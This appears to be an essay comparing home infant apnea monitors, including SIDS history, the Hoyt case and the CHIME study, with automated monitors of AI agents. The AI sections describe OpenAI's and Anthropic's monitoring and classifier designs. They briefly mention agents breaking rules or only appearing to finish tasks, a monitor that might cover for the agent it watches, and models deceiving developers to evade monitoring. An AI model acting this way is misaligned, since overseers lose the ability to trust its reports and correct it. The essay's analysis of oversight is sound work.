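# Lessons from Home Infant Apnea Monitors for the Automated Monitoring of AI Behaviour

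## What home apnea monitors and AI monitors are, and how each works

A home apnea monitor is an electronic device that sounds an alarm when a sleeping baby stops breathing for too long. Parents began using these monitors in the 1970s, mostly in the hope of preventing sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), the sudden, unexplained death of a baby. The monitors came into wide use, but no good evidence ever showed that they lowered the death rate, and medical guidance no longer recommends them for preventing SIDS.

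Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now run AI monitors, which are automated systems, often themselves language models, that read what another AI system does or writes and flag suspected misbehaviour. Their protective value, meaning how much they reduce actual harm compared with not using them, is also unproven. Doctors have had fifty years to study the infant devices, and what they learned is relevant to judging AI monitors, though the differences between a baby and a computer program limit the comparison.

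### SIDS and apnea

SIDS is the sudden death of an infant under one year old that stays unexplained after an autopsy, an examination of the place of death and a review of the clinical history. *Home Cardiorespiratory Monitoring in Infants at Risk for Sudden Infant Death Syndrome* (Sodini, Paglialonga and colleagues, 2022) takes this definition from the US government's child health institute. Doctors diagnose SIDS by ruling out every other explanation, so two deaths with this diagnosis may have had different causes. About 90 percent of the deaths occur before six months of age, with a peak between two and four months and a median age of 11 weeks. A family would therefore need to monitor an infant for months rather than years to cover the dangerous period.

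Apnea is a pause in breathing. In central apnea, the infant makes no effort to breathe, so the chest does not move. In obstructive apnea, the infant tries to breathe and the chest moves, but a blocked airway keeps air from getting through. A single episode can involve both.

Most pauses are harmless. A widely used dividing line between normal and pathologic pauses comes from *Infantile Apnea and Home Monitoring* (1986), the statement of a panel of doctors and other specialists convened by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Short central pauses, of up to about 15 seconds, can be normal at any age. So can periodic breathing, which is three or more pauses, each longer than 3 seconds, with less than 20 seconds of breathing between them. The panel called a pause pathologic if it lasted 20 seconds, or if it was shorter but the baby turned blue or very pale, went limp, or showed bradycardia,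 an abnormally slow heart rate. A monitor on the chest can time a pause and count heartbeats but cannot detect that a baby has changed color or gone limp, so it applies only part of the panel's definition.

Parents sometimes find a baby who has stopped breathing, changed colour, gone limp or begun to choke, and who then recovers. Doctors call this an apparent life-threatening event. The definition depends partly on whether the episode frightened the person watching. Sodini and colleagues report estimates from 0.46 to 10 per 1,000 live births, with the highest where researchers relied on parents' accounts of past episodes. The NIH panel wanted doctors to abandon an older name, "near-miss SIDS", because it implied a close link with SIDS, which might be misleading. In 2016 the American Academy of Pediatrics proposed a milder term, "brief resolved unexplained event", for episodes that are over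 by the time a doctor sees the baby and that an examination does not explain.

### How a home monitor works

The parent attaches electrodes to the baby's chest, with adhesive or under a soft belt, and connects them by wires to a box near the cot. The box passes a very weak alternating current between the electrodes and measures the impedance, which is the chest's resistance to that current. Air conducts electricity poorly, so the impedance rises slightly as the lungs fill and falls as they empty. The box registers each rise and fall as a breath and restarts a timer. If the timer reaches a set limit, typically 20 seconds, an alarm sounds.

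The same electrodes pick up the heart's electrical signal, which the box uses to calculate the heart rate. It sounds the alarm if the rate drops below a second limit. Doctors consider the infant's age when they set this limit, because a baby's heart rate normally slows with age.

Once the alarm sounds, the response depends on the parent, who has to wake up, reach the baby, check its breathing and skin colour, and then touch or shake it gently. If that fails, the parent has to begin resuscitation. The NIH panel considered training in these steps essential and wanted parents to show they could resuscitate an infant before they took a monitor home. The panel described home monitoring as "not one but a cluster of interrelated services", and it also wanted support staff on call day and night and a quick way to replace a broken device.

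The method is limited because it measures chest movement rather than airflow. During an obstructive apnea, the chest keeps moving against a blocked airway, so the impedance keeps rising and falling and the monitor counts breaths that bring in no oxygen. The heart channel partly covers this gap, since the monitor can still respond if the lack of oxygen slows the heart. Sodini and colleagues describe conventional monitors as able to detect central apnea, but able to detect obstructive apnea only if the heart rate or blood oxygen also falls.

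Central apnea is easier to detect, and the NIH panel judged the impedance monitors of 1986 generally good at it. They still missed some apneas and raised some false alarms. Each heartbeat shifts a little blood and changes the impedance of the chest, and a monitor can count these small changes as breaths when the baby is not breathing. Movement can have the same effect, whether the baby wriggles or someone else moves the baby. If a healthy baby breathes quietly, the signal may be too faint for the monitor to register, and the alarm goes off.

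Engineers had other sensors available. A nasal thermistor, a small temperature probe at the nostril, responds to the breath itself, and an inductance plethysmograph uses bands around the body to track changes in its volume. Either might detect obstructive apnea. A pulse oximeter shines light through the skin to estimate the oxygen in the blood, which bears more directly on survival than chest movement does. The panel also considered monitors that tracked only the heart. These were cheaper and made fewer errors than breathing monitors, but nobody had yet shown that monitoring the heart alone was enough.

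A monitor can also include an event recorder, a memory that stores the signals around each alarm so that someone can check afterwards what happened. Researchers later relied on these recorders. The panel listed such a memory as desirable but noted that a recording triggered by an alarm misses any apnea that did not set off the alarm.

### How an AI monitor works

The AI systems that most need monitoring are agents, which are language models that work through a task in steps using other software. For example, a coding agent fixing a faulty program might open a file, run a test, read the error message, change a line and run the test again. Each use of other software is a tool call. The model usually writes out some reasoning, called its chain of thought, before it acts. The monitor works from a text record of the reasoning, the tool calls and their results.

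In March 2026 OpenAI described a monitor of this kind, which it runs on the coding agents its own staff use. A second model, at the time GPT-5.4 Thinking, receives the full record of each session, including the conversation, everything the agent saw, every tool call and the chain of thought. It looks for signs of misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the user or developer wanted. Suspected cases get a severity grade, and the more severe ones go to a person for review within 30 minutes. The flag, which is the monitor's alert that a session may contain misbehaviour, corresponds to the infant monitor's alarm, and the human reviewer corresponds to the parent.

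The two kinds of monitor differ most in the information and criteria they use. A home monitor receives two electrical signals and compares them with fixed limits. An AI monitor receives pages of text, including the agent's account of what it is trying to do, but has no fixed limit comparable to a 20-second pause in breathing. Whether an agent should have deleted a folder depends on what the user asked for, whose folder it was and what the agent had reason to believe. The monitor model has to weigh all of these, much as a human reader would.

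Unlike a chest electrode, an AI monitor may share a hidden fault with the model it watches. Developers monitor their models because they do not fully trust them, and GPT-5.4 Thinking was one of those models. OpenAI's researchers accepted this concern but still preferred to use their most capable models as monitors, partly because the misbehaviour they had found came mainly from an excessive drive to finish the task, or to appear to finish it. Such a drive gives little reason to expect a monitor to cover for an agent. The researchers also ran several monitors over each session, including older models, so that the check did not depend on a single model.

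OpenAI has since added to this design. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a series of layers: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response. An activation probe is a small program that analyses the numbers inside a model as it runs, rather than the text it produces. The model-based reviewer is the layer most similar to the March monitor.

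According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), when the company released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it extended misalignment monitoring beyond its own staff to all outside use of the model that involves tools, even though this takes significant computing power. It presents the monitor as an extra protection, and training the model to behave well as the main one. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a set of classifiers in this system, which are programs that sort their input into categories such as "safe" and "suspect". They check the model's reasoning and actions and automatically stop activity that may be unauthorized. Someone working in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, may then be asked to review the action before the task continues. For customers who reach the model through their own software, the task stops. OpenAI uses other classifiers to detect misuse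 by users, such as requests for help with a cyberattack, rather than misbehaviour by the model.

Some monitors examine each action before it runs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user to approve every command and file change, so nobody could leave a long job unattended. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, a classifier can instead review each tool call for destructive steps, such as the mass deletion of files. Auto mode had become the default setting by August 2026 (Vorwerck, 2026, *Running auto mode in production*). Claude Code also inspects files, web pages and command results before the agent uses them, and adds a warning if the text appears to contain instructions meant to hijack the agent (InfoQ, 2026).

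In OpenAI's version of the advance check, Codex works inside a sandbox, a closed-off area with limited access to files and the network, and must ask before doing anything outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a separate agent now answers these requests in place of the user. According to OpenAI's documentation for the feature, *Auto-review*, the sandbox's limits stay the same, and the reviewer checks only requests to cross them, not everything Codex does inside.

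Home apnea monitors have no equivalent of these advance checks. A classifier can block a command before it runs, but a home monitor cannot breathe for the baby and can only alert someone. OpenAI's March 2026 monitor also works by alerting someone, so it is the closer comparison.

### Sensitivity, false positive rate and base rate

The same few quantities describe the accuracy of any alarm, whatever it watches.

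| Term | Meaning | Infant monitor | AI monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | The share of real events that the monitor detects | Of all dangerous pauses, the share that set off the alarm | Of all sessions with misbehaviour, the share that the monitor flags |
| False positive rate | The share of harmless cases that the monitor wrongly flags | Of all periods of safe breathing, the share in which the alarm sounds | Of all harmless sessions, the share that the monitor flags |
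| Base rate | How common the real event is among everything monitored | The share of monitored periods with a dangerous pause | The share of sessions with misbehaviour |

Suppose an AI monitor reads 10,000 sessions and 20 of them contain real misbehaviour, a base rate of 0.2 percent. If it flags 18 of those 20, its sensitivity is 90 percent. If it also flags 50 of the 9,980 harmless sessions, its false positive rate is about 0.5 percent. A better monitor would have a higher sensitivity and a lower false positive rate, but the base rate would stay the same because it depends on how often the agents misbehave.

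Sensitivity and the false positive rate tend to rise and fall together. If a manufacturer cut the limit on a home monitor from 20 seconds to 10, the alarm would catch more of the dangerous pauses but also go off for many normal ones. The NIH panel found that signal processing meant to stop monitors from missing apneas could, in rare cases, produce false alarms. Similarly, a developer who tells an AI monitor to flag anything faintly suspicious will catch more misbehaviour but also get more false alarms.

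A home apnea monitor detects a fairly common event in the hope of preventing a very rare one, so a base rate means little unless it specifies which event it counts. In 1986, SIDS killed about 2 in every 1,000 infants born in the United States. By 2019, according to Sodini and colleagues, the rate was 33.3 per 100,000, or about 1 in 3,000. Breathing pauses and slow heart rates that cross a monitor's limits are far more common, even in healthy babies. AI monitors are in a similar position if, as seems likely, small rule violations greatly outnumber the disasters that developers worry about.

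### Three questions to ask of a monitor

Sensitivity measures only how reliably a monitor detects its target event, so a device with high sensitivity could still save nobody. Judging a monitor requires a different kind of evidence for each of three questions: whether it measures correctly, whether the signal means danger, and whether using the device reduces harm.

Correct measurement is the easiest to test. The NIH panel called it efficacy, meaning that the monitor detects an apnea and sounds its alarm. A sleep laboratory can check this within a few nights by fitting the same babies with a second, better sensor and comparing the two records. For an AI monitor, people can read a sample of sessions and check how often they agree with its flags.

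Finding out whether long pauses in breathing signal danger requires studying babies, not improving the electronics. The idea that such pauses lead to SIDS owed much to a 1972 paper, and by 1986 many doctors and researchers were working as though it were true, but the panel warned that nobody had substantiated it. Even if a monitor timed every pause to a tenth of a second, the babies who paused could still be mostly different babies from those who died. With AI, it is similarly uncertain whether the behaviour that monitors flag leads to the harm that people fear. An agent that ignores a restriction in order to finish a job has misbehaved, but however accurate the monitor is, researchers have to study agents to find out whether the ones that do such things are the ones that will one day cause serious damage.

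Protective value means the reduction of harm, which the panel called effectiveness. According to the panel, it depends on a suitable device, trained parents, steady technical and professional support, a family that keeps using the monitor, and someone in the house who can end an apneic episode when the alarm sounds. If any of these is missing, an infant can die even though the device works perfectly. An AI monitor depends on a similar chain, because somebody has to read the flag in time, recognise a real problem among the false alarms, and have the authority and technical means to stop the agent or undo what it did. Tests of the monitor model leave out all of these steps. To learn whether a monitor protects anyone, researchers have to compare outcomes with and without it, and in 1986 the panel could find no randomized study of adequate size that had done this for any group of infants.

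## How home monitors spread before anyone had shown that they saved lives

Parents and doctors adopted home monitors before any study had shown that the monitors saved lives. By the time the NIH panel met in 1986, American families were using tens of thousands of them, and much of the reasoning for their use came from a single paper about five babies.

### Five babies in Syracuse

In *Prolonged Apnea and the Sudden Infant Death Syndrome* (1972), Alfred Steinschneider, a paediatrician in Syracuse, New York, described five infants. Three had come to him at about one month old because they kept turning blue and nobody could find out why. He recorded the infants' breathing and eye movements over several sleep sessions, watched them on an apnea monitor, and counted every pause of 15 seconds or more. Two of the five later died, apparently of SIDS. Steinschneider concluded that apnea was "part of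 the final pathway" to such deaths, as quoted in *Waneta Hoyt* (2018) by the science blogger Neuroskeptic. He was the first to suggest managing apnea at home with a breathing monitor, according to *Apnea Monitoring by Means of Thoracic Impedance Pneumography* (1989), a technical report from AAMI, the US association for medical instrumentation.

Even if accurate, this evidence was weak. There were only five infants, and most had come to Steinschneider because something already seemed wrong with them. His threshold of 15 seconds was also low, since the NIH panel in 1986 considered central pauses of about that length normal at any age.

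The two babies who died were sister and brother, and their mother, Waneta Hoyt, had already lost three children. According to The Seattle Times' *5 Babies Mourned, But Then A Confession* (1994), the last two spent most of their lives on monitors in the Syracuse hospital, and each died within a day of going home. Nurses on the ward raised concerns about the mother at the time, as Neuroskeptic recounts. *Pediatrics*, which had published the paper, also printed a letter from a doctor who brought up child abuse. Steinschneider replied that one must always consider abuse in SIDS cases, but that he and the nurses had found these parents warm and supportive.

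In 1986 Linda Norton, a forensic pathologist from Dallas, told a Syracuse prosecutor, William Fitzpatrick, that a paper in a medical journal might describe a multiple murder in his area. Fitzpatrick read the paper and thought it described a homicide. Six years later, as district attorney, he obtained the youngest child's medical records and noticed that every breathing attack had happened while the boy was alone with his mother. Police questioned Hoyt in 1994. She confessed to suffocating all five children but then recanted, and her side cited Steinschneider's paper as evidence of her innocence. She was convicted of five counts of murder in April 1995. Deseret News reported that she died of cancer while serving 75 years to life and appealing her conviction.

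If the verdict is right, the two deaths no longer support Steinschneider's theory, and his evidence is reduced to three babies who had long pauses in their breathing and lived. That removes the paper's main reason for believing that apnea leads to SIDS, though it took much larger studies to refute the idea itself.

Jerold Lucey, who edited *Pediatrics* in 1972 and was still editing it in 1997, wrote in its October 1997 issue, "We should never have published this article." He complained that some physicians still believed SIDS ran in families, and added, "It doesn't--murder does." This goes too far, since the medical literature contains evidence of families with more than one SIDS death, though five in one home would be an extraordinary coincidence. Lucey also described 25 years of monitoring as a useless attempt to "do something" for the victims.

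Others accused Steinschneider of dishonesty. Palusci (2022) reviews *The Death of Innocents*, a book by the journalists Richard Firstman and Jamie Talan, and reads it as showing a career that moved from over-interpretation to falsified findings. Steinschneider said any errors were "honest mistakes", according to *SIDS*, California Healthline's summary of a Syracuse newspaper's investigation. The dispute over his honesty matters less for judging monitors than the fact that so many other people acted on five cases.

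### From one paper to an industry

Parker Petit was an aerospace engineer in Georgia whose six-month-old son died of SIDS in 1970. A year later he founded Healthdyne to build a home monitor. According to *Tragedy to Triumph*, a 1988 Los Angeles Times profile, he had the support of Steinschneider and of his son's paediatrician, who became Healthdyne's medical director and sat on its board. Healthdyne sold about 70,000 monitors between 1977 and the profile's publication.

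In 1978, after what AAMI called "a vigorous debate", the American Academy of Pediatrics recommended monitoring equipment for managing prolonged apnea. Hospitals set up apnea programmes that assessed infants, supplied monitors and trained parents. Many doctors also began to screen babies with a pneumogram, a 12- to 24-hour recording of breathing and heart rate, to identify those who needed a monitor. In 1986, the NIH panel found that no prospective controlled study had shown that the test could predict SIDS, and advised against using it for screening.

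*Technology-Dependent Children* (1987), a report to Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment, cites a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) estimate that 40,000 to 45,000 home monitors were in use. It also gives an estimate that doctors had prescribed only 6,800 to 17,000 monitors because of an apparent life-threatening event. On those figures, between 15 and 43 percent of the monitors went to babies who had had such an event. The rest presumably went to premature babies, siblings of SIDS victims, and babies whose parents or doctors were simply worried.

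*Home apnea monitoring and sudden infant death syndrome* (Malloy and Hoffman, 1996) used a 1988 national survey to estimate what share of babies had home monitors. Among babies who weighed under 1,500 grams at birth, 44 percent of non-black infants had one, compared with only about 20 percent of black infants. Medical need alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Among babies of normal weight, the share was a little over 1 percent in both groups. Because most babies are of normal weight, even that small share was a large number of infants, and the NIH panel had judged that the costs and disadvantages of monitoring outweighed the possible benefit for a normal newborn.

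Home monitoring kept growing after the panel's verdict and Hoyt's conviction. In 1999 Alan Spitzer, a professor of paediatrics in Philadelphia who favoured monitoring, wrote in *To Monitor or Not to Monitor* that more young infants were on home monitors than ever before. He cited an estimate that 15 to 20 percent of the 400,000 premature babies born each year in the United States, or 60,000 to 80,000 infants, were monitored at home. He also quoted an angry editorial from *Pediatrics*, whose writer estimated that hundreds of millions of dollars had been wasted and added, "More people are living off SIDS than dying from it." The pressure to cut back grew in 2001, when a large study of monitored babies led the paediatrician Alan Jobe to call for "a severe curtailing" of the technology, according to HealthDay's *Value of Home Infant Monitors Questioned*.

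Regulation came late and focused on whether the monitors worked reliably. The FDA classified breathing monitors in 1982 as devices that needed a performance standard. In 1986, the NIH panel thought a mandatory standard might be necessary if a voluntary one did not appear within a year or two. The FDA published its proposal, *Performance Standard for the Infant Apnea Monitor*, in February 1995. It would have required a second way of detecting trouble, a backup battery, a self-test, and resistance to electromagnetic interference, which was a serious problem. These requirements were sensible for a device with an alarm, but a manufacturer could have met them all without showing that its monitor prevented deaths.

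### Why nobody waited

Fear of SIDS is the best-documented reason. Newspapers and magazines reported that the syndrome killed between 7,000 and 10,000 American babies a year, and Time's *A weapon against crib death* called it "a killer that leaves no clues." Bereaved parents lobbied, politicians including Walter Mondale supported them, and in 1974 Congress passed a law that directed public money to SIDS research and counselling. Some of the demand for monitors came from families rather than doctors, since the NIH panel encouraged clinicians not to prescribe a monitor just because parents asked for one.

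The apnea theory suggested a way to act on that fear. If a baby dies because it stops breathing, and a touch can start it breathing again, then an alarm that wakes the parents should save the baby. The argument is easy to follow, and each step is true of some babies. Premature infants in hospital do stop breathing and recover when a nurse touches them. Spitzer found the theory attractive for this reason, but admitted that nobody had established it.

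It is harder to show that people turned to monitors because they had nothing else. Doctors had no effective advice to give on SIDS until 1992, when the American Academy of Pediatrics began telling parents not to put babies to sleep on their stomachs. A doctor facing frightened parents would probably rather have offered a machine than nothing. But the lack of alternatives was partly due to the enthusiasm for monitors. The panel wanted researchers to pay more attention to causes other than apnea, and Palusci argues that Steinschneider's theory drew millions of dollars away from better research.

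The financial ties are well documented, but their influence on doctors is less so. Petit, the head of Healthdyne, which sold monitors, founded the American SIDS Institute in 1983. Steinschneider, whose paper had created the demand for monitors, worked at the institute and represented it at the 1986 NIH conference. A Healthdyne employee also served for a time on the committee behind AAMI's technical report. That report lists healthy babies born after a SIDS death in the family among the main groups for monitoring, although the NIH panel had found no clinical evidence to support monitoring after a single such death. None of this proves that anyone prescribed a monitor for money. The panel said only that possible profit should not materially affect the decision, and asked for disclosure of conflicts of interest. Spitzer allowed that "some unscrupulous physicians" might try to profit but thought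 most were making a rational choice. Petit's original motive was plainly grief, and Healthdyne lost $35.2 million in 1984 and $21.3 million in 1986, which he blamed largely on changes in government reimbursement.

Doctors' fear of blame is the explanation with the weakest support. The American Academy of Pediatrics revised its monitoring statement in 1985 partly to clarify medical-legal issues, so it was at least aware of them. Spitzer wrote that a hospital would risk being sued if it failed to monitor babies in intensive care, but he wasn't describing home monitoring. It is only a plausible guess that family doctors worried more about a baby dying after they had refused a monitor, which would be a disaster for everyone, than about the expense and lost sleep caused by an unnecessary one.

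Apparent success probably mattered as well. The Los Angeles Times credited Healthdyne's monitors with saving thousands of babies, on the basis of letters, poems and tapes sent to the company. Such messages prove very little. Suppose each of the 70,000 monitors went to one baby, and that without a monitor these babies would die of SIDS at five times the average rate of 2 in 1,000. About 700 would die and 69,300 would live. Even if the monitors prevented no deaths, nearly every family would have a healthy child, many would remember an alarm in the night, and some would write to thank the manufacturer.

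### Baby socks and other consumer monitors

Hospitals and doctors controlled most of the early market. The NIH panel wanted to keep it that way and said over-the-counter sales "should be strongly discouraged." Parents who bought a monitor in a shop would have no training in what to do when it went off and nobody to ring when it broke. The panel also expected false alarms to send many healthy babies to apnea centres.

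Consumer electronics made this advice hard to enforce. The best-known example is Owlet's Smart Sock, which uses a pulse oximeter to track a baby's heart rate and blood oxygen and sends alerts to the parents' phone. Owlet sold it directly to families of healthy babies. In October 2021 the FDA sent Owlet a warning letter because it considered the sock a medical device that the company had no authorisation to sell. Owlet withdrew it from the US market and replaced it with the Dream Sock. In November 2023 the FDA authorised the Dream Sock to show parents a baby's pulse and oxygen level and to alert them when a reading left a preset range. In September 2025 the agency warned parents against infant vital-sign monitors that it had not authorised.

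The FDA therefore distinguishes authorised devices from unauthorised ones, which is useful if the worry is a wrong oxygen reading. But authorisation does not mean that a device prevents deaths, because the FDA authorised the sock without requiring evidence that it prevents SIDS. A parent who hears that the FDA has authorised a baby monitor could easily miss this.

In 2016 the American Academy of Pediatrics told parents not to use home monitors to reduce the risk of SIDS. Manufacturers and other supporters of the devices answer that the Academy cited only four studies, that three dated from the 1980s, and that the fourth, from 2001, was by its own account not designed to test whether monitors lower the SIDS rate (Braceworks' *In the debate over ‘SIDS monitors,’ evidence is thin all around* sets out both sides). They are right that old studies of chest electrodes cannot settle what a modern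 oximeter does. But a lack of evidence against a product is a poor reason for a healthy family to buy it, and the companies are better placed than anyone to pay for the missing study.

### The same pressures on AI developers

AI monitors have spread faster than the infant devices did. In March 2026 OpenAI described a monitor for its own staff's coding agents, and by September it was monitoring outside customers as well. Automatic review was the default in Claude Code by August. OpenAI wants a backup to training, while Anthropic's classifier is also a convenience because it lets long jobs run unattended.

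SIDS was killing thousands of American babies each year when home monitors spread, but the worst outcome that AI developers describe, a system that escapes human control on a large scale, has not happened. AI monitors mostly find smaller problems, such as agents that break a rule to finish a task. So there is not yet a figure like the SIDS death rate that could show whether the monitors are failing to prevent the worst outcome.

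The mechanism by which monitoring prevents harm looks stronger for AI, at least for ordinary damage. An infant monitor detects a pause in breathing that may be unrelated to the death it is meant to prevent, whereas an AI monitor can detect the harmful act itself, such as a command to delete a company's files. A classifier that blocks that command has prevented the deletion. The argument is much closer to the apnea theory when developers hope that catching small violations, or worrying sentences in a chain of thought, will also protect against a rare catastrophe.

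Paediatricians in 1978 had no alternative to the monitor, but AI developers have several. They can train a model differently, restrict its access to files and networks, require a person's approval, or decline to release it. All of these have drawbacks or gaps, and no known training method guarantees good behaviour, but developers cannot justify a monitor by saying that they have nothing else to try.

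Monitoring earns money for AI developers less directly than it did for Healthdyne. A developer that monitors its own models pays for a great deal of computing and earns nothing from the flags. But it can sell an agent that works for hours without supervision, which customers will accept more readily if the agent is monitored. The closest parallel with infant monitors is the early discharge of premature babies. Spitzer calculated that a single day in hospital could cost as much as three or four months of home monitoring, so a monitor that let a baby go home early paid for itself at once, whether or not it ever saved a life. Automatic review in Claude Code likewise replaces a person who would otherwise approve each command. It is an inference that money influences developers in this way, but in both cases the monitor replaced more expensive supervision, and it was certain to save money but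 not certain to protect anyone.

Regulation and the prospect of blame already give developers reasons to monitor their models. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework named an automated monitor on a model's explicit reasoning as a suitable early safeguard against models that might scheme against their developers. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published that July, lists monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs among its examples of safety measures, and mentions chain-of-thought transparency as an emerging one. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report certain serious incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring. The California law does not order anyone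 to run a monitor, and the European code offers monitoring as one option, but a developer without a monitor would find its absence awkward to explain after an accident. None of the three documents calls for a comparison of harm with and without a monitor.

### The case for adopting early

Some people had good reason to use a home monitor before 1986. The NIH panel recommended monitoring, or an alternative treatment, for a few groups at very high risk, such as babies who had needed mouth-to-mouth resuscitation, though it acknowledged that no controlled trial had proved that monitoring worked for them. The parents of such a baby could not wait years for the results of a trial, because the baby might die in the meantime.

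Spitzer observed that hospitals monitor nearly every baby in intensive care, although nobody has properly shown that this works either, and no one proposes to stop. He also reminded critics that before families had monitors, they took shifts at the bedside. His own programme had sent home more than 3,000 infants in nearly seven years without a death among the premature babies, when he would have expected five or six. That record is less impressive than it looks, because parents began putting babies to sleep on their backs during those years, and Spitzer conceded that opponents would expect similar results without monitors. But the general argument is sound, because a cheap precaution against a grave harm does not need the same proof as an expensive one.

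This argument applies fairly well to AI monitors. They do not disrupt a family's sleep, a developer can switch them off or improve them within days, and researchers can learn from their records how agents misbehave, even if no flag ever prevents a disaster. A developer that refused to monitor its agents until someone had proved a benefit would be hard to defend.

The trouble with infant monitors began when early use became normal practice. In 1986 the NIH panel warned that unless researchers ran proper trials soon, "we may lose the opportunity." In 1999 Spitzer wrote that the chance of a randomised study was long gone because people on both sides felt too strongly. AI developers can still compare what happens with and without a monitor, but turning one off will get harder as more customers expect monitors and more codes of practice and laws require them.

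## Whether the monitored signal comes before the harm

Home monitors responded to pauses in breathing, but parents wanted them to prevent deaths. The monitors could do this only if the pauses led to the deaths, which would make the pauses a precursor of SIDS rather than a marker.

A precursor is an event on the causal path to a harm, so interrupting it can prevent the harm. A marker is a sign that accompanies a raised risk of harm but need not lead to it. For example, a pan of smoking oil is a precursor of fire, because the oil will ignite if it gets much hotter, and turning off the heat in time prevents the fire. Old scorch marks on the wall behind the cooker are a marker. They suggest that someone in the house is careless with hot pans, which makes a fire more likely, but scrubbing them off would not reduce that risk.

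Markers can help a fire officer who is short of time decide which houses to visit first, such as those with scorched walls. But an alarm that responded to scorch marks would not save anyone. People can easily mistake a marker for a precursor because both are more common in houses that later burn.

### The apnea hypothesis as an argument

The case for home monitors rests on three premises:

1. Prolonged apnea comes before SIDS and leads to it.
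2. A monitor in the home can detect the apnea in time.
3. Interrupting the apnea prevents the death.

NICHD's *Study Raises Questions About Relationship Between SIDS & Events Detected by Home Monitors* (2001), a press release from the US government's child health institute, similarly reports that researchers had assumed that if they could detect such events, they could interrupt them and so prevent SIDS.

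All three premises have to be true. If the first is true, babies who die of SIDS should have had more long pauses in breathing than similar babies who live. The pauses should also occur at the ages and times of day when these deaths occur, and factors that raise the risk of SIDS should usually make the pauses more frequent.

### Looking back from the deaths

The most direct test is to record many babies and later examine the recordings of those who died. In a study published in the British Medical Journal in 1983, the British paediatrician David Southall and his colleagues made 24-hour recordings of heart rhythm and breathing movements from more than 9,000 infants. Fewer than 30 of the infants later died suddenly and unexpectedly, and none of their recordings showed a prolonged apnea.

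This is strong evidence against screening babies with a single recording, but weaker evidence against the hypothesis. One day is a small part of a baby's life, and long pauses could have begun later. The number of deaths was also small. Even if one in ten SIDS victims had long pauses, a sample of this size would include none of them about one time in twenty.

Medical histories also provide little evidence that apnea precedes SIDS. According to the NIH panel, a national study of SIDS cases found that only 2 to 4 percent of the victims had a hospital record of apnea of prematurity, the breathing pauses common in babies born early. Fewer than 7 percent had a history of an apparent life-threatening event. Hospital records leave out pauses that nobody noticed, so the true shares may be higher. But in the same study, recorded apnea was no more common among the victims than among other babies of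 the same birth weight and ethnicity. Premature babies made up 18 percent of SIDS deaths, so being born early does raise the risk. Because apnea is also common in premature babies, it could look dangerous even if it contributed nothing to the deaths.

Sodini and colleagues' review describes a study of 180,017 infants, of whom 163 had proven apnea and 503 died of SIDS. Only five infants were in both groups. About 3 percent of the babies with proven apnea therefore died of SIDS, compared with about 0.3 percent of all the babies in the study. A baby with proven apnea was roughly 11 times as likely to die of SIDS as the average baby, and chance does not explain the difference.

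The same five deaths are only 1 percent of the 503 SIDS deaths. Even if every baby with proven apnea had gone home with a perfect monitor and a parent who never failed to respond, at most those five deaths would have been prevented. A relationship between apnea and SIDS clearly exists, so Sodini and colleagues go too far in citing the study as evidence against any relationship. But apnea can be a good reason to worry about a particular baby and still account for almost none of the overall death rate.

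### The CHIME study

The largest study of babies' breathing at home was the Collaborative Home Infant Monitoring Evaluation (CHIME), conducted at five American medical centres from May 1994 to February 1998. *Cardiorespiratory events recorded on home monitors* (Ramanathan, Corwin and colleagues, 2001) reported the main results from 1,079 infants, who were followed for the first six months after birth. According to HealthDay, 306 were healthy babies born at full term. The others belonged to six groups at higher risk of SIDS, including premature babies, siblings of SIDS victims, and babies who had had an apparent life-threatening event.

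*The Collaborative Home Infant Monitoring and Evaluation (CHIME) Study* describes a new monitor that researchers and manufacturers built for the study. It combined bands around the body, a heart recording, a pulse oximeter, and a motion sensor that also registered the baby's position. Its event recorder kept the signals from before, during and after each event. *Cardiopulmonary monitoring at home* (2001) compared the monitor's results with those of human scorers. The monitor detected 96 percent of breaths and every clinically significant bradycardia, but it also reported 737 slow heart rates that the scorers did not find. The researchers judged it better than conventional monitors.

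An event counted as conventional if it crossed the usual alarm limits, such as a 20-second pause in breathing, and as extreme if it crossed stricter limits, such as a 30-second pause.

| What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Infants | 1,079 |
| Hours of monitoring | 718,358 |
| Events that crossed the conventional limits | 6,993, in 445 infants (41 percent) |
| Events that also crossed the extreme limits | 653, in 116 infants (10 percent) |

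The recordings add up to about 82 years, or four weeks per baby. Conventional events, the kind that would set off an ordinary monitor, were common even in healthy full-term babies, so they are weak evidence that a baby is in danger. Among full-term babies, the share with at least one extreme event was similar in every group, including babies whose brother or sister had died of SIDS and babies with no known risk.

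Premature babies had more extreme events, but only until 43 weeks after conception, or about three weeks after their due date. SIDS is most common between two and four months of age, which for a full-term baby is roughly 49 to 57 weeks after conception. Most of the extreme events were therefore over before the most dangerous period began, and Ramanathan and colleagues concluded that such events were unlikely to be immediate precursors of SIDS.

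The timing argument depends on counting age from conception rather than from birth. A baby born eight weeks early is 11 weeks old at 43 weeks after conception, and 11 weeks is the median age at which SIDS occurs. The argument holds only if the risk of SIDS depends on how mature a baby is, not on how long ago it was born.

CHIME was too small to repeat Southall's comparison of babies who died with babies who lived. In 1990 the American SIDS rate was about 1.3 per 1,000 births. Even at three times that rate, we would expect only about four deaths among CHIME's 1,079 infants. The study also recorded many episodes of obstructed breathing, which ordinary home monitors do not sense.

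If long pauses lead to SIDS, they should be more common where the known risk factors for SIDS are present. *Extreme and conventional cardiorespiratory events and epidemiologic risk factors for SIDS*, a later analysis of the CHIME recordings, found no statistical association between extreme events and any known risk factor. Extreme events happened less often in the early morning, when SIDS is more common. Babies whose mothers smoked had fewer conventional events, although smoking during pregnancy is one of the main risk factors for SIDS. The analysis did find fewer extreme events in healthy full-term babies than in siblings of SIDS victims or babies with a previous life-threatening event. This seems to conflict with the main paper, but the main paper compared only the full-term babies in each group, and the difference had disappeared by 43 weeks after conception.

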